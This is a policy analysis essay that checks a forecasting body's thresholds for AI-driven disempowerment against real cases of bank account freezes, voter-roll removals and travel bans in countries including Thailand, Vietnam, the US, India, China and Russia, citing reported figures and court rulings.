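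Regulators and banks have a good argument for freezing accounts before they have proof of fraud. Thais lost almost 98 billion baht to online fraud in one year. Scammers move stolen money on within about three minutes, while victims often take more than 18 hours to notice, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025). A bank that waits for proof will usually find the account empty. This justifies freezing money quickly on weak evidence, but not keeping it frozen after the first few days, because the money can no longer be moved and the bank has time to check.

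### The headline figures

The table compares four cases with FRI's thresholds, counting each account as a separate person. The British and Chinese figures come from McCaslin and colleagues, who gave them for scale. The number of accounts in Vietnam comes from VietnamPlus, and the country's population from Comsure's *The State Bank of Vietnam has deactivated over 86 million bank accounts* (2025). The Thai figure comes from The Nation's *Digital ministry freezes 1.18 million mule accounts*.

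| Case | Reported figure | Threshold | Reported figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2019/20 | Nearly 800,000 accounts | 1% of 67 million people = 670,000 | 1.2% of the population |
| China, 2022 | Over $5 billion | 0.5% of $18 trillion = $90 billion | 0.03% of GDP |
| Vietnam, from September 2025 | Over 86 million accounts | 1% of 101 million people = 1.01 million | 85% of the population |
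| Thailand, November 2023 to January 2026 | 1,183,326 accounts | 1% of 66 million people = 660,000 | 1.8% of the population |

Only China falls short on this crude comparison, and it does so by a factor of about 18. The freeze there had lasted at least nine months, not a year, and its alleged cause was fraud by the banks' shareholders, not a decision by software. It is also unlikely to have affected 1% of the population. That would be about 14 million people, with an average of some $360 each. (Officials also used health codes against some of the depositors, which belongs with restrictions on travel.)

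The other three cases need more care, because accounts are not people and a block may not last.

### The United Kingdom

FRI took its figure from a *Financial Times* article. The nearest official number comes from the FCA, which reported that British financial firms "exited" 761,437 customers for financial crime reasons in 2019/20. If that is the source of FRI's figure, "froze" is the wrong word, because exiting a customer means ceasing to do business with them, and the firm may well have returned their money.

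The FCA's total of 761,437 customers covers lenders, investment firms and others as well as banks. Banks and building societies ended their relationships with only 256,176 customers that year. The total can also count the same person more than once. The FCA put it at 0.16% of all the customers that firms reported, which implies about 476 million customers, or seven for every UK resident.

Banks and building societies dropped 473,556 customers in 2024/25, almost twice as many as five years earlier. Even if each was a different person living in the UK, they would make up only about 0.7% of the population. Banks and building societies also refused 1,076,895 would-be customers for financial crime reasons, but a refusal doesn't take away money that somebody already has, and one person may be refused several times.

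Suspensions are closer to what FRI had in mind, but the data on them are poor. The FCA asked 34 firms how many personal accounts they had suspended in the year to June 2023. The middle half of firms reported suspending between 0.1% and 2.3% of accounts. The FCA thought the data too inconsistent to average, and the ranges don't include how long the suspensions lasted. The UK would meet the test only if a large share of them lasted a year, which seems very unlikely because the consent procedure ends after about six months.

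### Vietnam

Vietnam's central bank required account holders to verify their identity biometrically. The country had around 200 million accounts before the rule, about two per person. Only 113 million personal accounts and 711,000 belonging to organisations passed, and banks were to delete the rest from 1 September 2025. The central bank described the deletion as a clean-up to prevent fraud. An Asia Times article, written by an employee of a company that sells payment software to Vietnamese banks, said the deleted accounts were dormant, duplicated, unverifiable or opened by people who did not want to be traced.

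If that description is right, most owners lost nothing. By August 2025, banks had verified more than 120.9 million individual records, covering every active account with digital access, according to The Investor's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* (2025). Vietnam has fewer people than that, so many customers must have verified themselves at more than one bank.

However, the threshold would be met if only about one in 85 deleted accounts held meaningful savings and each of those accounts had a different owner. Elderly people in remote villages and Vietnamese living abroad might have missed the deadline. The published totals count accounts, not owners or balances, so they don't show whether the threshold was met. Anyone who lost access in September 2025 and never regained it has now been locked out for over a year, which is long enough to meet the duration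 requirement.

AI's part was probably small. Software that matches a face to the photo on an identity card relies on machine learning, so an owner whom it wrongly rejected could fairly be called a victim of an AI system. But an owner who never came forward lost her account under a rule that a clerk could have applied without AI. Getting back into the banking system also involves people, because State Bank of Vietnam (2025) rules require a face-to-face meeting as well as a biometric check to open an account.

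VietNamNet gives a better estimate of the number of people under suspicion. It reports that the central bank flagged nearly 300,000 customers for possible fraud, about 0.3% of the population, and blocked transactions worth $56.9 million, about $190 per customer.

### Thailand

Thai authorities mostly identify suspect funds by tracing payments. When a victim reports a scam, banks follow her money from account to account and suspend the funds they find. In September 2025, these suspensions affected market vendors and other small businesses that had unknowingly taken payments from criminals. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) describes queues at cash machines and food stalls that stopped accepting transfers. An assistant governor of the central bank said "we have to cast a wide net" because victims report scams so late.

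Officials replied that they were not freezing whole accounts. Banks suspended only the suspicious sum, for at most seven days unless the police found grounds to seize it, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). About 10,000 accounts were affected in the week before the outcry. Banks promised to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. These suspensions are far too short to meet FRI's test.

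Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September, and banks unblocked 11 of them. Most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money, but a vendor who sold lunch to a scammer would have one too. If reviewers treat that link as proof of guilt, they repeat the mistake that froze innocent people's accounts.

Longer blocks apply to "mule accounts", which scammers use to move stolen money, often in the name of someone they have paid or tricked. The digital ministry's total is 1.18 million, but the governor of the central bank said in September 2025 that it had "dealt with" over 2.8 million mule accounts. *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers' Accounts* (Tomas, 2025) reports more than three million frozen accounts. These figures may measure different things. The ministry's figure would fall below the threshold if holders had an average of 1.8 or more frozen accounts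 each, which is plausible for people who rent accounts to criminals. It also covers 27 months and doesn't show how many accounts stayed frozen for a year.

Thailand froze criminal assets worth about $108 million between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). This is far below the test's threshold of 0.5% of GDP, which would be more than $2.5 billion.

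Since March 2026, banks in Thailand have had to refuse, suspend or close the accounts of anyone on a national blacklist, though the authorities can remove people they find innocent, according to Thairath Online. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) reports that under stricter draft criteria from August 2026, once the authorities identify the owner of a mule account, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts and refuse to open new ones. Anyone whose accounts are suspended by mistake could call a hotline, prove their identity and ask for a review.

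The 351,000 closures Xinhua reported over nine months average 39,000 a month. If each account had a different owner who stayed on the blacklist, the list would pass 660,000 people after about 17 months. A year later, in early 2028, all of them would have been without a bank for at least a year. This overestimates the number of people, since many mules surely have several accounts, but it makes a yes by 2030 conceivable on numbers alone.

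The condition that AI be involved is harder to meet. Following a payment from one account to the next doesn't require a trained model, and neither does the central bank's plan to speed up freezes by connecting its fraud registry directly to the banks' software. But the draft criteria also provide for freezing high-risk accounts before any victim has complained. That requires predicting which accounts scammers will use, and a classifier is an obvious choice for this.

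FRI's test also counts guilty people. A money mule who knowingly rented out his account counts as much as a vendor who sold lunch to a scammer, provided the mule has lost a non-trivial fraction of his own assets. Many mules may not have lost that much, because the money passing through their accounts was never theirs.

### A non-trivial fraction, and closed accounts

The test counts people who lose access to "a non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets, but FRI does not define the phrase. Suppose a woman has £60,000 in a pension that she can't touch for ten years and £1,500 in her current account. If her bank blocks the current account, she loses access to only 2.4% of her financial assets, but she may not be able to buy food because that was all the money she could spend. It makes more sense to measure the fraction against the money a person could otherwise have used. She would then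 count, while a man who loses an old account with £3 in it would not. The choice of measure could decide whether the Vietnamese case meets the test, since many of the deleted accounts presumably held very little.

A spending limit can delay access to money without preventing it. Thailand's central bank is introducing daily limits of 3,000 to 10,000 baht on transfers and payments by 12- to 18-year-olds. A teenager with 30,000 baht in the bank can still spend all of it within ten days. A much lower limit, such as 10 baht a day, would amount to a freeze.

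Closing an account and returning the balance should not normally count, because FRI's wording is about access to money and the customer still has her money, even if she has lost a very important service. This excludes most of the British account closures from the comparison. According to HM Treasury, British banks must usually give two months' notice of a closure, or 90 days under contracts made since 28 April 2026, so that customers have time to move their money. They can give less notice, or none, in limited circumstances.

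The exception is a customer who has no other account to put the money in. A bank that suspects fraud can add her name to a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, and hundreds of other firms will then see her as a possible fraudster. Britain's nine largest banks and building societies must offer a basic account to eligible people who can't get another one, but they must refuse if opening it would break fraud or money laundering laws. If a bank wrongly suspects a customer of either, she could go a year without being able to pay in her cheque.

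## Voters removed from rolls and ballots rejected

AI systems meet FRI's voting test if they prevent at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a single national election. The test has no minimum duration, probably because restoring a wrongly removed voter after the election doesn't give her back her vote, whereas a bank that wrongly freezes an account can return the money later.

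### Where software can stop a vote

In most democracies, people can vote only if they are on an electoral roll. Officials have to remove voters who die, move away or lose their eligibility, and with millions of names they can't do this by hand. They use software to compare the roll with other lists, such as death records or another state's roll, and find entries that seem to describe the same person. If the software wrongly matches a living voter with a dead stranger who had the same name, the voter can be removed from the roll.

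Citizenship checks similarly match voters against immigration or social security records. Even when the software finds the right person, it can wrongly flag her as a noncitizen if the record dates from before she became a citizen.

Software can also search the roll itself for implausible entries, such as a man listed as only 12 years younger than his father. Such an entry probably contains an error, but it may only be a mistyped age.

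People who vote by post often have to sign the envelope. Software can compare this signature with one on file, score the similarity, accept close matches and send the rest to staff. Signatures change with age and illness, so a strict cut-off will flag many genuine voters, and staff who trust the score too much will confirm the software's mistakes. But even if half of a country's voting-age citizens voted by post, officials would have to wrongly reject one postal ballot in ten to meet FRI's threshold.

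### Matching names and birth dates

Many matching systems look for two entries with the same name and date of birth. In a large roll, many different people share both, so a match is not strong evidence that the entries belong to one person.

Let *N* be the number of voters, *q* the chance that two random voters have the same first and last name, and *D* the number of possible birth dates. There are about *N*²/2 pairs of voters, so the expected number of pairs who share a name and birth date by coincidence is roughly

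*N*²/2 × *q* / *D*

Suppose that *q* is one in 500,000 (an invented figure) and that birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 dates.

- With 10 million voters, there are 50 trillion pairs. About 100 million of them share a name, and about 4,600 also share a birth date.
- With 100 million voters, there are 5,000 trillion pairs. About 10 billion share a name, and about 457,000 also share a birth date.

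Ten times as many voters produce a hundred times as many false matches. A rule that causes little trouble in one state can therefore fail badly when several states pool their rolls. The true number of false matches would be higher for the same *q*, because names go in and out of fashion and people who share one tend to be close in age.

Kansas ran the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, which compared the rolls of participating states to find people who had registered twice. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues used national records of who voted in the 2012 presidential election to count pairs of votes with matching names and birth dates. They then subtracted the number of pairs expected by coincidence. The remainder implied that about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice, though an audit suggested that the true rate might be lower because of small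 errors in the voting records.

At that rate, a roll of 100 million voters would contain 25,000 double voters, and the coincidental pairs in the example would outnumber them by 18 to 1. Goel and his colleagues also had Crosscheck data with partial Social Security numbers, which helped them tell whether two registrations belonged to one person. They tested a proposed rule for removing the older registration whenever two matched on name and birth date, and found that it could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

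In principle, also comparing the last four digits of Social Security numbers would divide the number of coincidental matches by about 10,000, leaving only 46 in the larger example. Better matching would not fix records that are out of date.

### Citizenship checks in the United States

The US government built the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants could receive public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. SAVE has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, or 0.04%, as potential noncitizens, according to a government filing cited in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

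SAVE's best-documented errors come from old data. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security records may never be updated to show their citizenship. According to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026), SAVE checks these records first and searches other databases if they show that the voter isn't a citizen. But SAVE could search some of the Department of Homeland Security's most accurate records only with an immigration identity number, which it couldn't always find. Coincidental matches are probably not its main weakness, because it can search by full or partial Social Security number, according to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS’s citizenship database raises new election concerns*.

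Local officials who checked the flags found very different error rates. The Texas total in the table comes from La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas*, and the Arizona figure comes from Latina Lista's *Who Decides Whether Our Name Stays on the Voter Rolls?* (2026), which cites the news site Votebeat.

| Place | Voters flagged | Flags found to be wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
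| Texas | 2,724 | 578 (21%) | La Nación |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | At least 12 (14%) | ProPublica and The Texas Tribune |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half | ProPublica and The Texas Tribune |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 dropped after a data update (81%) | ProPublica and The Texas Tribune |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | First 60 checked | 52 (87%) | Latina Lista |

These rates are shares of the people flagged, not of all registered voters. The 578 citizens wrongly flagged in Texas are about one in 31,000 of the state's 18 million registered voters, though naturalised citizens bear most of the risk. Some of the rates are also too low, because officials could confirm citizenship only for people who replied or whose papers another agency already held. The elections administrator in Denton County removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had told him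 to, but his "gut feeling" was that most of them were citizens.

In Texas, 506 of the 578 known errors occurred because the state ran its check before SAVE had received the voters' passport data. Waiting for the data would have prevented these errors.

Election offices treated flagged voters very differently. Missouri told local officials to block flagged voters from voting while the state checked the results, but the election board in the city of St. Louis declined on its lawyer's advice. Texas counties gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. La Nación reports that Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso County kept all 165 of its flagged registrations. In Fort Bend County, nine citizens were off the roll during the March 2026 primary.

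Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division that runs SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system only supplies information and that states must decide how to use it. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that "no system is 100% accurate". Asked whether his office should have barred voters before checking the results, he called it a "good point". His Texas counterpart, Jane Nelson, wrote to the federal government in April 2026 about inaccurate results, but in the same letter she called SAVE a "critically important data set", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

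The tool does find some ineligible voters. In Denton County, 14 of the flagged people had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them anyway. Broderick's defence would be convincing if every state investigated before acting. It is much weaker where a state cancels a registration because nobody answered a letter, since the flag alone is then enough to remove a voter who doesn't respond.

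A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, and the Supreme Court revived it on 25 September while the case continues. The ruling came too late for mass removals before the November midterms, because federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election. The government's own lists were even less reliable. In October it sent California the names of 20,000 "likely" noncitizens. Academics who analysed the list found that 42% of the people named were not on the state's current roll (Joffe-Block, 2026, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*). One county found birth dates as late as 2044. The Justice Department sued to stop officials from counting the ballots of voters whose citizenship nobody had verified, but the courts refused.

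Ordinary failures can affect far more people. For nearly a year, a Texas agency failed to forward voter registrations from people who renewed their driving licences online. Counties have since received at least 500,000 overdue records, according to Latina Lista. That is over 180 times the number of Texans SAVE flagged.

### India's Special Intensive Revision

India's Election Commission is checking electoral rolls, one group of states at a time, in a process it calls the Special Intensive Revision. Voters already on the roll have to establish their eligibility again. The former judge Sharma writes in *Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of Electoral Rolls* that the purpose is to include every eligible voter and exclude everyone else. Critics argue that the process puts the burden of proof on people the law presumes are entitled to vote.

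India's revision of its voter rolls began in Bihar, where the roll shrank by 4.7 million names between June and September 2025, according to Anand's *Yes SIR, no voters*. Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* puts the nationwide total at 70 million by March 2026. These totals don't show how many people wrongly lost their vote, because a roll that officials have neglected for years will contain many people who have died, moved or registered twice.

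Software played its largest known part in West Bengal, a state with about 77 million voters. It compared people's details with the roll of 2002 and flagged "logical discrepancies". The Straits Times (2026) lists the grounds:

- a name spelled differently in 2002 and 2025
- more than six voters linked to the same ancestor
- an age gap between parent and child outside the range of 15 to 45 years
- a gap of less than 40 years between grandparent and grandchild
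- a gender that did not fit the name

These rules would catch some fraud, such as strangers claiming the same man as their father. They would also flag all seven children of a large family, and anyone whose name a clerk had spelled differently a generation ago. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, found that the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, or 17% of the roll, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41%. It is hard to believe that two in five voters in a state are suspicious, so the Madhya Pradesh figure is probably due more to the rules than to fraud.

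The Reporters' Collective also reports that the Commission deployed the software untested and without written instructions. According to the journalists, the Commission had already told the Supreme Court that an older program for finding duplicate voters was ineffective, and had stopped using it.

An official was supposed to consider each case before summoning anyone, but West Bengal's officials printed and signed the notices in bulk because they had too many flagged cases and too little time, according to The Reporters' Collective. On 19 January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the flagged names and said that affected voters should be able to submit documents or objections, according to News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026).

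When the Commission published its "final" roll on 28 February, 6.01 million West Bengal voters were still "under adjudication", meaning judicial officers had yet to decide their cases. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission's lawyers, the officers later rejected 47% of cases. The Wire puts the number of people deleted at 2.716 million, so if the officers decided every case, they restored about 3.3 million.

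The officers restored more people than they rejected. The Commission can cite the rejections as evidence that the software found real problems, although someone who can't produce an old document may still be a citizen. People who were rejected could appeal to a tribunal, but only two of the 2.716 million are known to have had a hearing before the state election. Online appeals were little help in rural areas, where only about 19% of people have internet access.

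The Supreme Court refused to let people with pending appeals vote, according to Scroll's *Bengal*, although the judges remarked that the Commission seemed to have departed from its own procedure by introducing the new category in West Bengal. The court also said it couldn't interfere with a result unless the winning margin was smaller than the number of people excluded.

The legal position is still unclear. The court ruled on the Bihar revision on 27 May 2026, and the Commission's lawyer later argued that the judgment had upheld every stage of the process. On 28 October the judges corrected him, saying they had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category only as an interim arrangement and had never ruled on whether it was lawful, according to Rediff's *Legality of 'logical discrepancy' in voter rolls not decided* (2026). The Commission has also claimed the court's support for a declaration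 form that new voters must complete. Onmanorama's *ECI’s claim of SC backing for declaration form untenable* (2026) notes that the court never examined the form and that two election commissioners reportedly objected to it.

In August the court tried to limit the harm from removals, saying that being taken off the roll does not by itself take away people's other rights (Jain, 2026, *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss*).

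Whether AI did any of this is also disputed. The Straits Times attributes the flags to an "AI-based algorithm", and Rediff calls the Commission's software an AI and tech platform. But most of the published rules require only subtracting, counting and comparing spellings. Judging whether a name suits a man or a woman might require a trained model, though a long list of names would also work.

### Five per cent of voting-age citizens

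The United States has roughly 240 million citizens of voting age, so FRI's threshold would be about 12 million people. SAVE has flagged 28,635. Even if every flag were wrong and everyone flagged lost their vote, the system would need to flag about 400 times as many people to reach that threshold.

Felony convictions kept 6.1 million Americans from voting in 2016, according to the source that McCaslin and colleagues link to for their 2.5% reference figure. That is more than 200 times the number of people SAVE has flagged. State laws exclude these people deliberately, but FRI's wording doesn't require the exclusion to be a mistake. If AI systems became responsible for enforcing felony bans, the people they correctly excluded could count too.

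American officials set aside provisional ballots until they have checked whether the voter is eligible. In 2024, they rejected about 436,000 of them. About half were rejected because the voter was not on the roll, according to Latina Lista. The rejections equal about 0.2% of voting-age citizens. This figure leaves out people who stayed at home because they knew they were off the roll, but it suggests that the country is far from the threshold.

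### Prevention and inconvenience

FRI's wording covers only people who could not cast a vote or whose votes officials threw out. A reasonable reading would count anyone who had no realistic way to fix the problem before the polls closed. This would include a voter who has no passport when she needs one, or who learns of the problem on the evening of the election, but not a voter who is merely inconvenienced by having to find her passport and visit an office.

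On this reading, most of the American cases are hard to count as disempowerment. Texans whom officials had removed from the roll could get back on it immediately by showing proof at a polling place, according to KERA News (2025). In North Carolina, nearly 1,400 flagged voters received letters two days before early voting began. They were still entitled to vote, but Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) warns that some may have thought otherwise.

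Arizona, Utah and South Dakota gave ballots with only the federal races to some voters who hadn't proved their citizenship, including 47,000 people in Arizona. Being unable to vote for governor or mayor is a serious loss, but FRI's test would not count these people because they could still vote in the national election.

West Bengal is the clearer case of people being prevented from voting. Citizens whom a judicial officer had wrongly rejected could appeal, but almost no one got a hearing in time, and the court would not let them vote while they waited.

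### A national election in a liberal democracy

West Bengal was electing a state assembly, so on a plain reading its deletions can't meet the test. Even if the state were counted because its 77 million voters make it more important than many countries, the 2.716 million people deleted after adjudication are only 3.5% of its roll. To reach 5%, roughly 1.1 million of the about six million other names that had been removed or were in doubt for other reasons would have to belong to eligible citizens whom AI systems had kept from voting. The wording suggests that the percentage refers to the whole country's citizens, in which case the threshold is about 50 million people and no single state's deletions could come close.

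India's next general election is due in 2029, just before FRI's deadline. The 70 million names removed by March 2026 are equivalent to about 7% of voting-age citizens. The test could be met if most of those names belonged to living citizens who were still off the roll in 2029, and if AI systems were responsible, but both conditions look unlikely. Bihar's revision, for example, did not initially use the "logical discrepancy" category. But India's revision continues, and software that can flag 41% of a state's voters could do great harm if officials removed flagged voters without a hearing.

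Even this might not count, because the test applies only in "a liberal democratic country" and FRI doesn't say who decides which countries qualify. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates political systems, has classed India as an "electoral autocracy" since 2021. Freedom House, an American organisation, calls it "partly free", and the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a "flawed democracy". FRI used V-Dem scores in another question in the same study, so they are a natural choice here, but the voting test doesn't require them.

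| Who counts as a liberal democracy | If only national elections count | If state elections also count |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that V-Dem classes as liberal democracies | India can't meet the test at any number of deletions | The same |
| Any country with regular competitive elections | India can't meet the test before 2029 | West Bengal reached 3.5% of its roll in 2026, or more if other removals count |

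V-Dem also distinguishes liberal democracies from "electoral democracies", which hold free elections but have weaker courts or fewer protections for individual rights. Read strictly, the test would exclude both electoral democracies and autocracies, so it would apply mainly in countries with strong courts, where judges are most likely to stop a mass removal before polling day.

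## Travel bans and cancelled documents

A travel ban takes effect only when someone checks a traveller against it, such as an airline taking a booking, a border guard scanning a passport or a traffic officer looking up a driving licence. FRI's movement test covers these bans and the cancellation of passports, licences and similar documents. The test is met only if AI systems restrict more than 3% of a country's residents in a single year, for at least three months.

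### From a list entry to a closed gate

The office that puts a person on a list rarely runs the checkpoint. It sends the entry to airlines, railways or border guards, whose software looks for travellers with the same name and birth date or the same identity number. The agent at the desk may see only a refusal, and usually can't explain it or correct the entry. If the agent's copy of the list is out of date, the agent may turn away someone the office has already cleared.

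Cancelling a document works in much the same way. The owner keeps the card, but an official database marks it as invalid, and he may find out only when a police officer looks it up.

A risk score can replace a list entry as the basis for a travel ban. A trained model could score every passenger on a flight, and the airline could refuse to board anyone who scores above a cut-off. Border agencies more often use scores to choose whom to question or search, which delays travellers without banning them.

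Many people first learn of a travel ban at the departure gate, because governments, like banks, avoid warning suspects. An innocent traveller then misses her flight before she can object to the ban.

### The US No Fly List

American officials decide who goes on the No Fly List, which is part of a larger terrorism watchlist. The standard for the larger list is an "articulable and reasonable basis for suspicion", according to Lawfare. The Transportation Security Administration compares passengers with the watchlist through a programme called Secure Flight. Airlines also keep their own lists, mostly of unruly passengers, but Lawfare found only about 3,000 people on them.

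Travellers can have trouble because their name or birth date resembles a listed person's. The Federation of American Scientists' *No Fly List* (2015) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had received more than 185,000 requests for redress and inquiries since 2007. These include complaints about delays and extra searches, so the total doesn't measure how many people were unable to fly.

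For years, people who challenged a listing could not get the government to confirm it. In June 2014 a federal judge, Anna Brown, called the procedure "wholly ineffective" and ruled it unconstitutional, according to Common Dreams (2014). The government announced a new procedure the following April, under which it would confirm some listings and give reasons. Lawyers for people on the list told The Intercept (2015) that the reasons were incomplete and that their clients still got no evidence and no hearing. One of the lawyers, Gadeir Abbas, who represented an American unable to fly home to Virginia from Kuwait in 2011, said that nobody can rebut a listing without knowing the precise grounds for it.

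The TSA's Secure Flight programme already checks passengers across the country, so it could enforce a much longer list. According to *Has the TSA added immigration enforcement to "Secure Flight"?*, from the campaign site Papers, Please!, the TSA has always told courts that the programme is only for finding dangers to aviation. A staff directive issued after 20 January 2025 still forbids sharing the data for ordinary law enforcement. A government could change that policy without building any new technology.

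### China's list of court defaulters

China's best-known travel bans come from a list that the Supreme People's Court set up in 2013. It names people who have failed to comply with a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. Many people outside China believe instead that the government gives every citizen a social credit score and bars those who score badly from travelling. No such national score exists, though some cities have tried points schemes and the company behind the payment app Alipay runs a private rating.

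A creditor who has won a case can ask the court to enforce the judgment. If the debtor can pay but refuses, or hides his assets, the court can list him. He then can't buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, though he can still drive or take a slower train. The ticketing software checks his national identity number, which should cause fewer mix-ups than checking names and birth dates. Depending on the grounds, the listing lasts either until he complies or for two years, which the court can extend in serious cases. If he pays, the court is supposed to take him off the list within three working days.

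By the end of 2018, the authorities had counted about 17.5 million refusals of plane tickets and 5.5 million of fast-train tickets. Each refusal counts separately, so a debtor who tries to book ten flights adds ten to the total. Press reports often confuse these figures with the number of people on the list, which was about 8.5 million in late 2023. Courts can also ban debtors from flying and making other expensive purchases without listing them, so the number of debtors banned from flying is higher than 8.5 million.

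The court makes the decision, and the software only applies it.

### Health codes

During the pandemic, Chinese cities and provinces gave residents a coloured code on their phones. People generally needed a green code to enter a station, office or shop. In an early version in Hangzhou, a yellow code meant seven days of isolation and a red code meant fourteen. The colour was based on residents' answers to a questionnaire and data about where they had been, and later also on their test results.

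Local authorities set the rules and didn't fully publish them, so people whose codes changed often had to guess why. Most of what is known about the codes is consistent with fixed rules, such as assigning a red code to everyone who had visited a certain building on a certain day. Some versions may also have used a trained model, though the codes could have worked without one.

In June 2022, people who had lost access to their deposits at several rural banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their health codes turned red, although many had no known contact with an infected person. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

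Human review normally allows someone to clear a person whom the system has wrongly flagged. In Zhengzhou, officials used their power over the system to flag depositors whom its ordinary rules would have left alone, so more accurate software would not have protected them.

### Russia's draft register

Russian enlistment offices once had to deliver draft summonses in person, which made the draft easy to avoid, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). In April 2023 Russia made electronic summonses equally valid and attached automatic penalties to them. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025), the register behind the summonses contains addresses, jobs, tax filings, medical data and court histories. The election commission must also supply voter roll data.

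Article 7.1 of the country's law on military service, *О воинской обязанности и военной службе* (1998), sets out the penalties as amended in 2023:

- Once a summons counts as delivered, a man liable for the draft may not leave Russia.
- If he hasn't reported within 20 days of the date on the summons and has no valid excuse, he may not drive, register a vehicle, take out a loan, or register as a sole trader or self-employed taxpayer. The state also suspends the registration of his property rights.

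Valid excuses include illness, a close relative's funeral and events beyond his control. In each case the register generates the decision automatically and the local military commissar signs it electronically. Comparing dates and checking whether the man reported doesn't require a trained model. The commissar is formally responsible because he signs, but Article 7.1 doesn't describe any check he must make first.

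#### From test to enforcement

The authorities tested the system in three regions before launching it nationwide in May 2025. That September, border guards stopped a 28-year-old from going on holiday a few days after he received a summons for a medical examination, according to IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025). At the end of the year, the other penalties still had little effect. Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) reports that a man who had received notice of the restrictions in November could still borrow money. A lawyer told Meduza that nobody had explained how the bans were supposed to take effect.

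Enforcement increased in 2026. By March, Russia had begun automatically barring men who missed a military summons from leaving the country, Kohanets reports in *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons*. That month, rights groups described the first known case of a conscript under five of the six further restrictions at once, according to The Insider's *Федеральная нотариальная палата РФ разослала регионам письмо об ограничениях* (2026).

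The newest account, *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам* (2026), is a user's post on the accounting site Klerk.ru that relays reports from rights groups. On the morning of 30 November 2026 alone, dozens of people contacted one group's advice line. Some had missed a summons recently and others as long ago as January. The exit ban now starts on the day the enlistment office posts the summons in the public register, whereas in 2025 The Moscow Times described a seven-day delay. The penalties do not include blocking bank cards or accounts.

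#### Errors at the border

In the second half of August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted the rights group Idite Lesom, and border guards had stopped 23 of them, according to UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* (2026). Men who have had trouble are more likely to call a rights group, so the share stopped among all conscripts who try to leave may be lower.

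UNN describes a 24-year-old reservist who had answered a summons in November 2025. The register recorded him as absent, so his enlistment office restricted his travel, and he learned of the restriction at passport control. The automatic exit ban is not supposed to apply to reservists.

Other men found that the register and the border system didn't match. One checked the register before flying from Moscow to Yerevan and saw no ban, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Призывников в РФ не выпускают из страны даже без полученных повесток*. Border guards refused him, and a few minutes later the ban appeared. Guards stopped another man at the airport, and the enlistment office then lifted his ban. Two days later guards stopped him again because their system reportedly still showed it.

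The opposite error also occurs. Klerk.ru describes a reservist who received notice of restrictions that nobody had imposed, and whose driving licence was still valid. Glavcom's *У Росії студентки і випускниці вишів отримують повістки до військкоматів* reports that women who had graduated in computing received summonses warning of penalties, and that one enlistment office told them it was a mistake.

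#### Getting the restrictions lifted

By law, the register must generate a decision to lift the restrictions within a day after the man reports or proves that he had a valid excuse. In practice this can take one or two weeks, according to Klerk.ru. A man can appeal through the state's online services portal and sometimes in court, but he may still have to visit the enlistment office in person. This makes seeking a correction unusually risky, because the same office can send him to the army.

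He could send a representative with a power of attorney, but The Insider reports that in September 2026 notaries in several regions refused to certify powers of attorney for conscripts. Estate agents in Vladivostok had already begun asking men for an extract from the register before property sales, because they feared the state would block registration of the sale. Private businesses can therefore exclude a man because of a register entry before any official has applied the corresponding penalty.

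### Three per cent of residents

The table gives the approximate number of people who would have to be under restrictions for each system to reach FRI's threshold.

| System | 3% of residents | People restricted | Usual duration | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US No Fly List, 2016 | 9.7 million | 81,000 listed, including people living abroad | Indefinite | Officials |
| Chinese court defaulters, late 2023 | 42 million | About 8.5 million listed, plus other grounded debtors | Two years, or until they comply | Courts |
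| Chinese health codes, 2020–2022 | 42 million | Unknown | One or two weeks | Mostly fixed rules, sometimes officials |
| Russian draft register, 2026 | 4.4 million | Unknown | Until the man reports | A fixed rule and an official's signature |

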